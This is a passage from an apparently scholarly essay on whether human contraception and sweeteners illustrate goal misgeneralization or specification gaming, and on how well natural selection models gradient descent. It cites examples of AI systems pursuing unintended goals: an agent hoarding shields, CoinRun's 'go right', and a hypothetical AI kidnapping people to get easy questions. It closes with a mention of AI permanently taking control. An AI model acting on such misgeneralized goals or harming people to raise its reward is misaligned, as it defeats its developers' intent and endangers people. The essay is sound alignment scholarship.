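The feedback and objectives tests give different results for sweeteners within a lifetime because the feedback test depends on what a person has already tasted. Before a woman's first can of diet soda, nearly everything sweet she had tasted contained energy. The feedback was correct, and her liking for sweetness carried over to a drink without energy, which the feedback test classifies as goal misgeneralization. Each can then adds a misleading reward to her experience, so the test's result changes to specification gaming. The objectives test gives that result from the start, because her brain would always have rewarded sucralose. The tests agree about sugar because people in rich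 countries have eaten more of it than they need since childhood. For someone who grew up hungry and then moved to a rich city, the feedback test's result for sugar would change in the same way.

Under the objectives test, contraception is goal misgeneralization if another child would have raised a couple's total reward, and specification gaming if it would not. The answer again depends on a counterfactual, and nobody can measure the pleasure that a child who was never born would have given.

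The feedback test avoids this question because it depends only on rewards that were actually received. When a couple first decide to use contraception, their earlier experience of sex included the risk of pregnancy, so no misleading reward contributed to the decision. After some months of protected sex, they have received many misleading rewards. The test's label therefore changes even though the couple's reasons and the number of children they will have stay the same, which makes it a poor account of what went wrong.

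The main-cause test settles the lifetime verdicts on sugar and sweeteners. If sweet tastes stopped pleasing people once they had enough energy, most of the overeating and most of the appeal of diet soda would disappear, so the reward is the main cause. Contraception is harder to classify this way because very different changes would each have led to larger families. One is a stronger longing for babies. Another is different learned values, judging by some religious communities in rich countries that have very large families, though their members are presumably born with much the same drives as their neighbours.

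The main cause is no clearer at the level of selection. In the invented example, some women value sex and sweetness for their own sake (design S) and others value only descendants (design D). D would have outcompeted S if ancestral women had occasionally been exposed to contraception, or if reasoning about descendants had been less demanding and more accurate. Either change would have prevented the failure, so neither the ancestral environment nor the difficulty of building D-type minds is its main cause.

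### Two meanings of "underspecified"

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes the feedback in such failures as underspecified rather than incorrect. Its simplest example is an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a customer, Alice. Her preferences score each flight −1 per unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night. She picks a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4, because −10 beats −12. The assistant looks for weights that explain her choices and settles on +1 per unit of cost, −5 for a stop and +2 for flying at night. These weights also favour the flight she picked, by 9 to 1. But given a non-stop day flight costing 4 and a non-stop night flight costing 8, the assistant books the night flight, although Alice would choose the day flight.

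The feedback was all true, since Alice really did make those choices. But one of Shah's readers drew the opposite conclusion about the code-writing AI, arguing that feedback with too little information to determine the goal is itself a failure to specify it. On that view, nearly every case of goal misgeneralization would count as specification gaming.

Wentworth similarly argues that if any system can do well in training and badly afterwards, the training objective did not match the real one, so the failure is outer. On this view, birth control is an outer failure because fitness in the ancestral environment differs from fitness today. Masturbation is an inner failure because it was always available and presumably reduced fitness a little, yet selection never removed it.

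Withdrawal is also much older than the pill, so Wentworth's rule would classify it with masturbation. French couples who used withdrawal to limit their families in the eighteenth century would then be examples of inner misalignment, while couples who take the pill for the same reason would be examples of outer misalignment.

Ngo objected that training conditions can never match the world exactly, so Wentworth's definition would make almost every failure after release an outer one. Wentworth replied that they need not match, as long as training produces systems that can cope with the differences that matter. He later concluded that the disagreement came from a difference in definitions. Evan Hubinger, lead author of the paper that introduced the terms, judges the reward by whether it would favour good behaviour given unlimited data. By that standard, a failure caused by too little data is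 not a flaw in the reward.

The word also misleads by suggesting that the feedback contained nothing to separate the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a game in which an agent earned points for collecting apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Researchers trained it in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Throughout training, it had received points for apples and never for shields, so the feedback did separate the two goals, but the agent did well enough without using that information. Likewise, our ancestors had plenty of sex that produced no children, and selection never rewarded them for it.

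*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* traces the dispute to an unstated division of labour between the reward and the training process. In its example, engineers reward an AI for answering questions correctly, and the AI kidnaps people to make them ask it easy ones. The reward rule seems incomplete because it did not penalize kidnapping. But nobody expects a rule about answering questions to mention kidnapping, so the training seems to have failed to teach something obvious. The essay proposes that engineers state in advance which duties belong to the reward and which to the training process. Nobody did this for natural selection, so a writer who blames the ancestral environment for lacking contraceptives is choosing the division of labour themselves.

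### While selection continues

The verdicts on selection assume that training ended before the test began, but selection has not stopped. For a system that never stops learning, Shah chooses a moment and treats everything before it as training and everything after it as the test. With contraception, the natural moment is 1960, when the pill went on sale, though that choice doesn't settle how long the failure lasts.

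The S and D example gives one answer. With contraceptives available, and if daughters always inherit their mother's design, the odds of D multiply by about 2.86 each generation. Suppose one woman in 1,000 has design D, so that the odds are 1 to 999. After n generations they are

odds of D = 2.86ⁿ / 999

D women are only 6 per cent of the population after four generations. They reach 35 per cent after six and 61 per cent after seven, so they become the majority in about two hundred years. The population shrinks before it recovers. If half of all children are girls, the original 1,000 women have about 180 female descendants in the sixth generation, and the number then begins to grow.

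Real inheritance is much weaker, since common genetic variants account for only about 10 per cent of the variation in family size. Suppose five women have none, one, two, three and four children, an average of two. Four of the ten children have a mother of four, three have a mother of three, and so on, so the average child's mother has three children, one more than the average woman. If the same is true of fathers, and 10 per cent of that difference passes to the next generation, the daughters will average 2.1 children.

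At an increase of 0.1 per generation, the birth rate would take nearly three centuries to rise by one child per woman, even if nothing else changed. The world birth rate has fallen by about one child per woman since 1990, so customs and living conditions currently have a far larger effect than inheritance. Heritability would have to be many times higher than 10 per cent to produce anything like the takeover in the S and D example.

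Like Jason Collins, one participant in the online dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* expects selection to favour people who pursue fitness, and thinks this may already be happening. The calculation supports the direction of the change, but not necessarily the claim that people will come to pursue fitness itself. Selection favours anything that leads to more surviving children, including a longing for babies, a dislike of contraceptives or a habit of forgetting to take them. These traits are new proxies for fitness, and they could stop increasing it when conditions change again.

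While selection continues, "goal misgeneralization" describes a stage that lasts until the learner's goals adjust to the new conditions. Ngo makes the speed of that adjustment part of the classification. If new feedback would quickly correct an agent's goals, a bad outcome is mainly caused by its current feedback. If the goals would persist through a lot of correction, the cause is earlier training or the learner's biases. Ngo treats this as a matter of degree and sets no threshold between ten updates and 100,000. Human desires are near the slow end, since selection changes them only a little in each generation.

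The label should eventually stop applying even if the adjustment never happens. If couples still limit their families after hundreds of generations of reliable contraception, the conditions will no longer be new. Selection will have had accurate feedback about contraceptives throughout, without producing people who respond to it. The failure would then resemble the one Wentworth sees in masturbation, where an imperfect search never found the better design.

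### Whether to sort failures at all

Shah advises against sorting arbitrary failures into outer and inner alignment failures. CoastRunners and CoinRun are clear cases, but he thinks many others are mixtures. He would rather use the distinction to structure a plan for building a safe system. Even then, he prefers more direct questions, such as how good the feedback is and what the AI knows that its overseers do not.

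Steven Byrnes argues that the distinction between outer and inner misalignment makes sense if the feedback depends only on what the system does and not on what it is thinking. A system can then do the wrong thing and be rewarded anyway, which is outer misalignment, or do the right thing for the wrong reasons, which is inner misalignment. By this standard both quiz scenarios are inner misalignment, because the AI was never rewarded in training for behaviour that the programmers did not want. Shah replied that the definition is coherent but rarely helps with real failures, since it does not specify how much bad feedback makes a failure an outer one.

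Natural selection meets Byrnes's condition because it responds to the children and relatives that people help to raise, whatever their motives. At that level, contraception is a fairly clear case of goal misgeneralization. The brain probably does not meet the condition. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that human social drives respond to thoughts as well as events, so a person can get a small reward just by imagining a friend's approval. A couple deciding whether to have another child may feel proud as they picture telling their parents, or ashamed as they picture telling their employer. If he is right, the distinction between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization is least reliable for the choices people make within their lifetimes that lead to small families.

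## Did evolution aim at fitness, and did it fail?

Calling contraception a failure of evolution, whether by specification gaming or goal misgeneralization, assumes that selection had a target and that people now miss it. Some critics say that selection never aimed at fitness, and others say that a species of more than eight billion cannot have missed it by much.

### Fitness as a target or a measure

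Peppered moths in England were once mostly pale, which hid them from birds. When factories blackened the cities, dark moths survived better there and became more common. After the pollution fell, the pale ones took over again. We can describe selection as favouring fitter moths throughout, or as favouring pale wings, then dark, then pale again.

Some critics of the evolution analogy conclude from cases like this that selection never optimized anything for fitness. In their view, selection acts on traits, and fitness measures how strongly it acts on each one at a given time.

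They illustrate this with a hobbyist who breeds moths for pale wings. One gene, with a pale and a dark version, controls the colour. Of 100 moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. The hobbyist lets all of the 36 breed, three quarters of the 48 and half of the 16, and each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene. The pale version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark version goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The difference comes from the hobbyist's taste in wings, and it would be odd to say that the hobby optimizes moths for fitness. If birds did the choosing, the numbers would be the same, so the critics see no reason to describe the birds' effect differently.

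Zack M. Davis applies the same reasoning to humans in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an AI pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Simplicia points out that we say farmers breed cows for milk, although we could insist that the farmers are "really" breeding them for fitness. If we describe nature as we describe the farmer, selection shaped humans to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease. People still want most of those things or something close to them, so on this description selection got roughly what it selected for.

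The usual reply is that the hobbyist picks a colour first, perhaps by tossing a coin, and the pale version's fitness follows from that choice, whereas nobody picks a colour in the wild. Soot makes pale moths easy to see, birds eat them, and dark moths become common because more of them live to breed. Survival and reproduction explain every change of colour, including the reversals, while no single colour can explain them all.

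Programs that learn a game by playing against copies of themselves go through similar reversals. AlphaGo might have won early games with a tactic that beat weak opponents, then lost with it once those opponents learned the defence. Its training would have first favoured the tactic and then discouraged it, but its makers were training it to win throughout.

In reply, the critics point to strains of bacteria that make a toxin that kills their neighbours and an antidote that protects themselves. Once only protected bacteria are left, strains that stop making the toxin save energy and take over. Strains that stop making the antidote then do the same, until none are protected and making the toxin is an advantage again. The critics liken this to rewarding AlphaGo for winning, then for losing, then for winning. But the bacteria that drop the toxin spread because they outbreed their neighbours, just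 as the toxic ones did, so dropping it is more like abandoning a tactic than losing a game.

Dynomight agrees with the defenders that evolution optimizes for reproductive fitness. Someone whose jokes delight attractive people but who never has children does not pass on the genes that made them funny. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) also hold, in *Scalar reward is not enough*, that fitness is evolution's single objective, though what fitness requires depends greatly on the environment.

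The defenders are right that selection applies a constant criterion, though it needs careful wording. The criterion is how many new individuals carry a gene compared with how many carry its rivals. It can't be the number of DNA molecules, or animals would gain by packing spare copies of their genome into every cell, which would take few resources.

Selection's constant criterion doesn't give evolution a purpose. Soares agrees that evolution cannot want anything, so it makes no sense to ask whether it "would have wanted" us to leave descendants or copies of our genome. He adds, in *humans aren't fitness maximizers*, that this is "not exactly making the situation any better". Evolution's lack of purpose doesn't bring what people want any closer to what selection favoured.

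### Whether organisms act as if they maximize fitness

Biologists also disagree about whether the animals that selection produces act as if they were trying to maximize their fitness. Ecologists who study behaviour commonly assume they do, but most population geneticists, who work out how genes spread, doubt that anyone can justify the assumption. The zoologist Alan Grafen set out to reconcile the two views with a series of proofs known as the Formal Darwinism project, which he introduces in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*.

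An early step was Grafen's *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (2002). The Price equation is a general formula for genetic change, and in its simplest form it is

Δḡ = Cov(w, g) / w̄

Here g is the fraction of an individual's copies of a gene that are of one version, and ḡ is the average of g, or the version's frequency in the population. The number of copies of the gene an individual passes on is w, with average w̄. The covariance, Cov(w, g), measures how much individuals with more of the version tend to pass on more copies of the gene. In the hobbyist's collection, moths with two, one and no pale copies pass on 100, 75 and 50 copies on average. The covariance is 6 and w̄ is 80, so the frequency of the pale version rises by 6/80 = 0.075, from 0.6 to 0.675. The equation has no term for colour, and it applies to any trait correlated with passing on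 more copies.

For each model of this kind, Grafen defines a corresponding problem in which an imaginary agent chooses the best available option, and he proves formal links between the two. He concludes that biologists should have "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximisation", a claim that *A commentary on "The Formal Darwinism Project"* (2014) quotes and criticizes.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, argues that the proofs do not establish a general principle, partly because "maximizing fitness" has several meanings. It can mean that selection reliably raises the average fitness of a population, which is often false. For example, selection alone can lower the average number of offspring when a few bushes evolve trunks, shade their neighbours and take their water. Trees replace the bushes, but once every plant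 is a tree, they shade one another, and each bears less fruit than the bushes did because its trunk uses so much energy.

It can also mean that when a population stops changing, every individual has the fittest available type. Sickle-cell anaemia is a problem for that version. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease, so people with one copy are the fittest where malaria is common. When both parents have one copy, about a quarter of their children inherit none and another quarter inherit two. The population in those places therefore settles into a stable mixture in which many people do not have the fittest type. Birch notes that some theorists avoid this problem by counting only equilibria that no feasible mutation could upset. He recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then checking whether those conditions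 held when a particular trait evolved.

Samir Okasha, another philosopher of biology, also finds no theoretical proof that selection generally maximizes fitness. His book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) helps with the human case by distinguishing between treating organisms as agents and treating natural selection as one. Biologists treat organisms as agents when they say that a cactus grows spines to protect itself from grazing animals, and they sometimes treat selection as an agent too. According to Robert Wilson's review, Okasha considers the language about organisms well grounded but thinks the language about selection often goes too far and causes confusion.

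Even for organisms he sets a condition, "unity of purpose", which requires that an organism's traits evolved because they contributed to its fitness. Genes that cheat in the making of sperm, as the t haplotype does in mice, undermine this unity. Wilson objects that hardly any organism will meet the condition if we apply it strictly.

Contraception is compatible with the claim that organisms act as if they maximize fitness, because that claim concerns populations that have had time to adapt to their environment, and humans have had reliable contraceptives for only a few generations. The cactus also shows that an organism can act as if it had a goal without wanting anything, so our ancestors could have behaved much as fitness maximizers would without any of them caring about fitness.

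### Eight billion people as evidence of success

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans are a great success by evolution's measure, which he takes to be the number of copies of human genes. He writes that humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. He compares critics who dwell on condoms to an engineer who faults one detail of a design and ignores how well the whole design works. Like Jason Collins, he expects that if other people stop having children, the genes of those who consciously want many descendants will spread.

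Cannell also argues from history that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of civilizations built by other animals that then died out. Nobody has found any. He looks to other species because he accepts that we would not be here to discuss the question if our own ancestors had stopped reproducing. But the ruins may be missing only because hardly any species became intelligent enough to build.

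The commenter TekhneMakre replied that selection promotes genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. TekhneMakre's example is a gene that slightly helps its carriers and slightly harms everyone in the species, carriers included. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that when a share p of women carry the gene, carriers have 2.1 − 0.6p surviving children each and other women have 2.0 − 0.6p. Carriers always have 0.1 more, so the gene spreads until every woman has it. The average falls from 2.0 children to 1.5, and the population ends up shrinking by a quarter every generation. An opposite gene, which slightly harms its carriers and helps everyone, dies out even though the species would be more numerous with it.

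Another commenter thought this measure absurd, since a gene that cut a species from a million members to ten, and was present in all ten, would get a perfect score. Cannell replied that species compete as well as genes, so a gene that does too well at its species' expense can fail in the long run. TekhneMakre accepted that both kinds of selection exist but thought that nearly all the selection that shaped humans was between genes within the species. That seems right, because people differ in how many children they leave in every generation, while species replace one another far more slowly. If so, our population of eight billion is not the measure of success that shaped us, because when every version of a gene becomes a thousand times more numerous, none has gained on the others.

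Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, where TekhneMakre offered another explanation for population growth. People invent technology for all sorts of reasons, and it gives them power over their surroundings, so more of them survive. A species with almost any goals would want food and medicine. This is true, but Cannell can still attribute part of the growth to evolution. World population has risen from about one billion in 1800 mainly because far fewer children die, and people worked to keep children alive largely out of parental love, a proxy for fitness that still works.

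A newer defence of humans' record on fitness holds that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left us with fewer descendants. Selection could have made people more obsessed with babies but did not, which suggests that a stronger obsession would have had drawbacks. People with a weaker drive had more time to maintain a community and think about their surroundings, and they eventually built the industry that let the population grow rapidly.

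The point about the drawbacks of a stronger drive is plausible, and it fits the experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which a simulated bird that earned reward only for eating worms ate about one in its life. The point about industry is harder to accept. Nobody can rerun history with a different drive, and the argument resembles TekhneMakre's example of a gene that helps everyone but harms its carriers. A better plough feeds the neighbours' children as well as the inventor's, so a gene that made people inventive but left them with fewer children would not spread unless most of the benefit went to relatives. Whatever its drawbacks before industry, a stronger drive would leave people in rich countries with more descendants now, judging by a Swedish population in which larger families had more descendants in later generations.

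### Limiting families before the pill

A different defence starts from the fact that people have always limited their families. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp, and they have fewer children than farmers, whose children soon start to work. Among the Tapirapé of central Brazil, custom allowed three children per family. Anthropologists recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, of which 54 ended in infanticide. Children also need years of care to survive, so the desire for sex alone can never have kept the species going. Parents also had to want the child, or at least look after it.

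Some critics conclude that evolution gave people several desires and a way of weighing them that responds to circumstances, and that this weighing still works as it always did. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is making modern people more like foragers than farmers, in which case we should expect small families.

This corrects the popular story that sex alone determined how many children people had until the pill arrived, but it doesn't show that our evolved desires still serve fitness. A forager who could carry only one infant might have raised more surviving children by giving birth to fewer, much as the birds David Lack studied do best with a moderate number of eggs. A couple in Stockholm can expect nearly every child to live, so stopping at two leaves them with fewer descendants, even if they weigh their desires exactly as the forager did.

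### What people want and what technology may change

Much of the disagreement about whether evolution failed comes from people answering different questions. In their dialogue, Cannell and TekhneMakre argue over whether it matters why someone has no children. Cannell says it doesn't, because many individuals in any species fail to reproduce, and dying early has the same evolutionary effect as choosing not to have children. TekhneMakre replies that the reason matters because it shows what the person was trying to do. Both are right about the question they are answering, which for Cannell is how human genes have fared and for TekhneMakre is what motivates people.

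Most of the evidence on motives favours TekhneMakre. Vamplew and colleagues list the things that animals find rewarding without learning to, such as eating when hungry, drinking when thirsty and sexual contact. Reproduction is not on the list, and a brain need not represent it as a goal. Cannell counters that some men have committed crimes to father more children through sperm donation, and that Elon Musk is on track to leave many descendants without seeming to plan it. TekhneMakre accepts the donors as examples but thinks they are very rare, and doubts that Musk is trying very hard, since he could father far more children by donating sperm.

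TekhneMakre also feels revulsion at the idea of a future in which every human is a copy of TekhneMakre, and imagines that others would feel the same about copies of themselves. Anyone who wanted only to spread their genes would consider that future the best possible outcome.

Davis's Doomimir holds that fitness appears nowhere in our motives, so its connection with what we do weakens as technology gives us more options. Parents in industrial societies can already help their children in many ways that do nothing to spread genes. If people could move their minds onto computers, he says, they would have no reason to keep the DNA. Soares expects that you would probably keep loving your children even if they gave up their genomes. Simplicia answers that aliens who studied our ancestors could have predicted that civilized humans would care about "sex and sugar and fun". But this argument is about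 foresight, and in making it she grants that our motives do not include fitness.

Cannell refuses to count forecasts that humans will abandon their genes, because they assume the failure they are meant to prove. TekhneMakre answers that people's present hopes are evidence about their present motives. That is true, but it is unclear how many people share those hopes, and hopes are weak evidence of what will happen.

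Cannell considers the extreme case of a single medieval person who suddenly takes over the world by magic. He puts the chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness at 50 to 90 per cent. He expects a large population to do better than one ruler, because the odd aims of individuals partly cancel out.

Others treat survival alone as the real target. On that view, people who left their bodies behind and spread through the galaxy would be selection's greatest success. But survival helps with almost any goal, so that success would be weak evidence about which goals selection had instilled. It is also unclear whether minds on computers would count, since selection on animals has only ever favoured genes made of DNA. People have to decide how to extend the old rule to a case that never arose, as with the captive programmers in Shah's quiz.

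### If either assumption falls

If selection had no target beyond the traits it favoured at each time, there was no single intended goal for people to misgeneralize. Judged by those traits, people have mostly kept what selection gave them, including sexual desire and love of their children. Evolution could still optimize something without having a utility function, meaning a ranking of possible futures that it tries to bring about. TekhneMakre came to agree that it makes little sense to say evolution has one, but a program that searches for faster computer chips has none either, and it certainly optimizes something.

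TekhneMakre kept the comparison under the name "selection-misalignment", in which a process selects strongly for one thing but produces a planner that pursues another, and the two coincide only under the original conditions. This description requires a criterion of selection but no purpose, so it still applies to couples who limit their families.

If selection aimed at nothing, the case for specification gaming within a lifetime is weakened less, because it never relied on fitness as the overall target. The taste for sweetness still spread because sweet food supplied energy. Only the "intended outcome" in the definition by Krakovna and colleagues becomes a problem, unless we imagine a designer like Byrnes's Ev.

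If humanity counts as a success instead, whether contraception is goal misgeneralization depends on whose success we measure, because both formal definitions require poor performance on the intended goal. If that goal is the total number of human genes, the label does not apply now, though it might if the population collapsed. If it is a person's share of the next generation, the label still fits a couple who could have raised four children but stop at one, regardless of population size. Gaming of the brain's rewards does not depend on population size either, because diet soda supplies sweetness without energy.

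If both assumptions are wrong, the human case looks more like training that worked, and some critics treat it as weak evidence that an AI would also keep the goals it was trained for as it grew more capable. Davis's Simplicia is optimistic for similar reasons, but grants that selection can surprise a breeder who has not thought carefully about what it rewards. Doomimir gives two examples. Experimenters who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate one another's larvae instead of breeding less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. In both cases people chose the criterion and knew what they wanted from it, so we can call these specification gaming through natural inheritance without imagining what evolution intended.

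## Is natural selection a good model of gradient descent?

Even if selection favoured fitness and people now fall short of it, we can learn about AI from contraception only if selection resembles the training of neural networks. Teachers still rely on this resemblance. For example, the review *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses contraception and the taste for sweet food to explain how a network can learn objectives that match its training formula only on the training data. Critics answer that selection is a much cruder process than gradient descent and that it shapes a different kind of thing.

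### The mathematical case for the comparison

Gradient descent calculates a slope and follows it. Selection calculates nothing, but in a simple model it also follows the slope, on average.

Treat a genome as a list of numbers, x, with fitness f(x). A parent leaves two offspring, an exact copy of itself and a mutant, x + m, where m is a small random change. One of the two becomes the next parent. Mutations are equally likely in every direction, and each number in the list changes with variance σ², which measures the typical size of a mutation. Suppose the mutant's chance of winning rises in proportion to its advantage:

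P(mutant wins) = ½ + k[f(x + m) − f(x)]

Because m is small, the advantage is very nearly m·∇f, the mutation multiplied by the slope of fitness. The lineage moves by m if the mutant wins and stays put if the copy wins, so the average step is

E[step] = E[m(½ + k m·∇f)] = ½E[m] + k E[m(m·∇f)] = kσ²∇f

The term ½E[m] is zero because mutations in opposite directions cancel out. The remaining term points straight up the slope of fitness. This is gradient descent with the sign reversed, since selection raises fitness instead of lowering an error, and the step size is kσ².

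In a simple example, the genome is a single number, fitness rises by 2 for each unit of it, mutations of +0.1 and −0.1 are equally likely, and k is 0.5. The helpful mutant has an advantage of 0.2 and wins 60 per cent of the time, while the harmful one wins 40 per cent. The average step is (0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1)/2 = 0.01, which matches the formula. But when the genome does change, it moves by 0.1, ten times the average step, and 40 per cent of these changes go the wrong way. It takes about 50 generations for the average progress to exceed the typical random variation.

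*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) considers a single network whose weights change at random, where each change is accepted or rejected according to its effect on the error. On average, this process amounts to gradient descent plus noise. The match is exact only as the changes shrink towards zero, but it also appeared in numerical tests with changes of ordinary size.

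Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, starts from population genetics. He points to an equation that the biologist Russell Lande published in the 1970s:

Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄

Here z̄ is a list of the population's average traits, W̄ is its average fitness, and G records the inherited variation in each trait and how the traits vary together. The population climbs the slope of fitness, moving faster in the directions where its members differ more. Grimmer argues that the mathematics of inherited traits has always been continuous, in reply to the objection that genes come in discrete units and so have no slope. He also proves that, for asexual organisms, several standard training methods become faithful simulations of evolution once they include the right amount of random drift.

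Lande's equation makes an argument about why people don't want fitness for its own sake more precise. If a trait does not vary, its entries in G are zero, and selection cannot change it however steep the slope. Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, thinks our ancestors did not vary in how much they valued inclusive genetic fitness, because none of them had a concept of it.

### Where the derivation stops

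The derivation depends on several assumptions that hold only roughly in nature. Real training breaks some of them too:

| Assumption | Living populations | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness depends only on the genome | It also depends on the surroundings and on other organisms | The error formula often stays fixed, but not when a program plays against copies of itself |
| The genome is a fixed list of continuous numbers | DNA is a string of four letters and can grow or shrink | The weights are such a list |
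| Mutations are equally likely in all directions | Some mutations are much more common than others | The computer calculates the direction |
| Each change is tiny | One mutation can disable a gene | Steps are small, but not vanishingly so |
| There is one lineage, with no mixing of genes | Sex mixes genes, and species split | Usually one network learns at a time |

The result can hold even without the last assumption. It holds in a large population if each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one appears. It also holds under sexual reproduction if everyone's descendants eventually interbreed and the mutations are too small to affect one another. But it no longer holds once a species splits.

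One critic objected that natural selection and gradient descent are random in different ways. Engineers estimate the slope from a small random sample of the data at each step, so if a sample contains many recipes, all the weights that help to predict recipes will move together. In the selection model, changes that don't affect fitness drift independently. The critic also pointed out that a method which only compares nearby points, and treats every direction alike, can only follow the slope. Almost any such method would therefore count as gradient descent, including methods that engineers choose between because they produce different networks.

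The derivation's defenders accept that the noise differs but consider it a minor detail, though it may matter for which goals a system ends up with. The derivation shows which way a lineage or a network will move from its current state. When several goals do equally well in training, two processes can follow the same gradient and still reach different goals. The derivation therefore gives the comparison some basis but does little to support any particular prediction.

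### Genomes, brains and weights

In the derivation, natural selection changes the genome, which has no desires itself but builds a brain that learns what to want during its lifetime. Gradient descent changes the network that acts, so critics say it corresponds to learning within a lifetime rather than to evolution.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes defines the evolution analogy by three features: an outer process searches automatically for an inner one, the outer process does most of the design work, and the inner process alone is the intelligent system. He doubts that engineers will build AGI, meaning AI with human-level general ability, in a way that combines all three. Automated search has to run each candidate program many times, so it works well for programs that are complicated but take little computing power, such as one that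 recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning methods rest on a few simple principles but take enormous computing power to run. Engineers who wanted machines with flapping wings, for example, studied how animals fly rather than breeding machines for many generations.

Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code that engineers write for training an agent. Learning within a lifetime then corresponds to training, an adult to the trained agent, and evolution to the engineers.

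The choice between these comparisons determines which process counts as training, and how we classify sweeteners and contraception largely depends on that. In Byrnes's version, the drives we inherit correspond to rewards that an engineer wrote, which supports calling diet soda specification gaming.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that the difference in scale makes evolution useless as evidence. Even if a brain changes only twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion changes in a generation of 20 years. Almost everything it learned is lost at death, except what culture preserves, while selection makes one slight adjustment to the species. To repeat evolution's mistake, Pope says, developers would have to build an inner learner whose rewards did not mention human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run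 without supervision. He compares evolution to a car company that used landmines as hubcaps, and says that other companies can learn nothing from its explosions.

Pope also denies that people moved from a training environment to a new one. A woman who grows up in Stockholm today was never trained as a forager, because her brain began learning at birth, in a world with contraceptives and diet soda. In his terms, foragers and modern people are separate training runs, whereas an AI that misgeneralizes is a single system that meets new conditions after its training.

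Pope is right about learned values. The woman in Stockholm came to want a small family there, and selection on foragers explains that wish only indirectly. But the genes for her sweet taste receptor spread long before anyone made sucralose, and they work in her much as they did in her ancestors, so they were shaped in one environment and now operate in another. The comparison with gradient descent therefore holds better for inherited drives than for the plans people build on them, and better for sweeteners than for the decision to stop at two children.

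In an answer to CuriousApe11 in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes agrees that evolution mostly designs a learner. He still considers it a perfectly fine example of the obvious truth that a system trained with a reward need not have the goal of maximizing that reward, or even know what the reward is, though he adds that other examples would do as well. He also traces part of the dispute to an older one about the role of learning within a lifetime. Tooby, Cosmides and Pinker give such learning a smaller role than he does, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to them. This dispute bears on the comparison because evolution resembles training more closely the more directly genes determine what people want.

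Some newer AI systems may also have two levels. Developers train models to reason at length before answering a question, and often reward only the answer, so the network resembles the genome and each passage of reasoning resembles a short lifetime. One reader asked whether this meets Pope's conditions. Another replied that developers can also grade the reasoning itself, which natural selection cannot do with an animal's thoughts, and that a network keeps its knowledge of human values from one passage to the next. Charlie Steiner expects that evolution might be a better comparison than human learning for future systems that do much more of their learning internally.

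Pope has roughly estimated how much each kind of evidence should shape our expectations about the goals of trained systems. He gave about 60 per cent to how individual people come to value things, 4 per cent to how evolution shaped human values, and 36 per cent to everything else, including experiments on neural networks. He later shifted much of the weight towards those experiments. The figures are only his impression, but Turner's point that billions of people have each learned their own values supports giving evolution a small share, as does the fact that researchers can still watch people learn.

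### The precision of feedback

Natural selection's feedback on a person's life is the number of children and other relatives who survive because of it. If someone makes a good choice at 20 and a disastrous one at 25, that number doesn't show which choice was the mistake. In the two-offspring model, each generation determines only whether a mutant beats its unmutated sibling. By contrast, gradient descent gives a network with a billion weights a billion separate corrections at each step.

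This precision gives developers a way to remove unwanted behaviour. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a summary of Pope's arguments, discusses Yudkowsky's example of ice cream. Our ancestors never encountered ice cream, so selection could not act against a taste for it. If developers notice that an AI has a taste they don't want, they can expose it to the temptation during training and penalize it for giving in.

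Gradient descent's corrections are precise, but they still depend on the training score. The CoinRun agent received such corrections and still learned the wrong goal. If a wrong goal doesn't lower the score during training, there is no gradient to remove it. Developers can penalize such a goal only after they think of a situation where it leads to the wrong behavior, as ice cream does for the human taste for sweetness.

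Pope's stronger point is that AI systems encounter human values during training. A language model learns from human writing, so it acquires concepts such as honesty and kindness. In terms of Lande's equation, the entry for the intended goal need not be zero, whereas the entry for fitness was. This removes one of the obstacles that selection faced, but a system can understand a goal without adopting it, just as some biologists understand fitness and still use contraception.

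Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares often say that countless inner structures would pass any given test, and that few of them resemble what the developers had in mind. Critics reply that gradient descent strongly favours simple solutions, partly because many different settings of the weights produce them, rather than choosing among these structures at random. This is a good objection to the counting argument, but simplicity helps only when the intended goal is also the simplest one that fits the training. In CoinRun, for example, "go right" was presumably simpler than "find the coin".

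### The comparison with selective breeding

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a response to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training, mainly because developers can deliberately shape training, much as animal breeders shape their stock. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely be both across the whole range of things people now do. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities. He still agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity.

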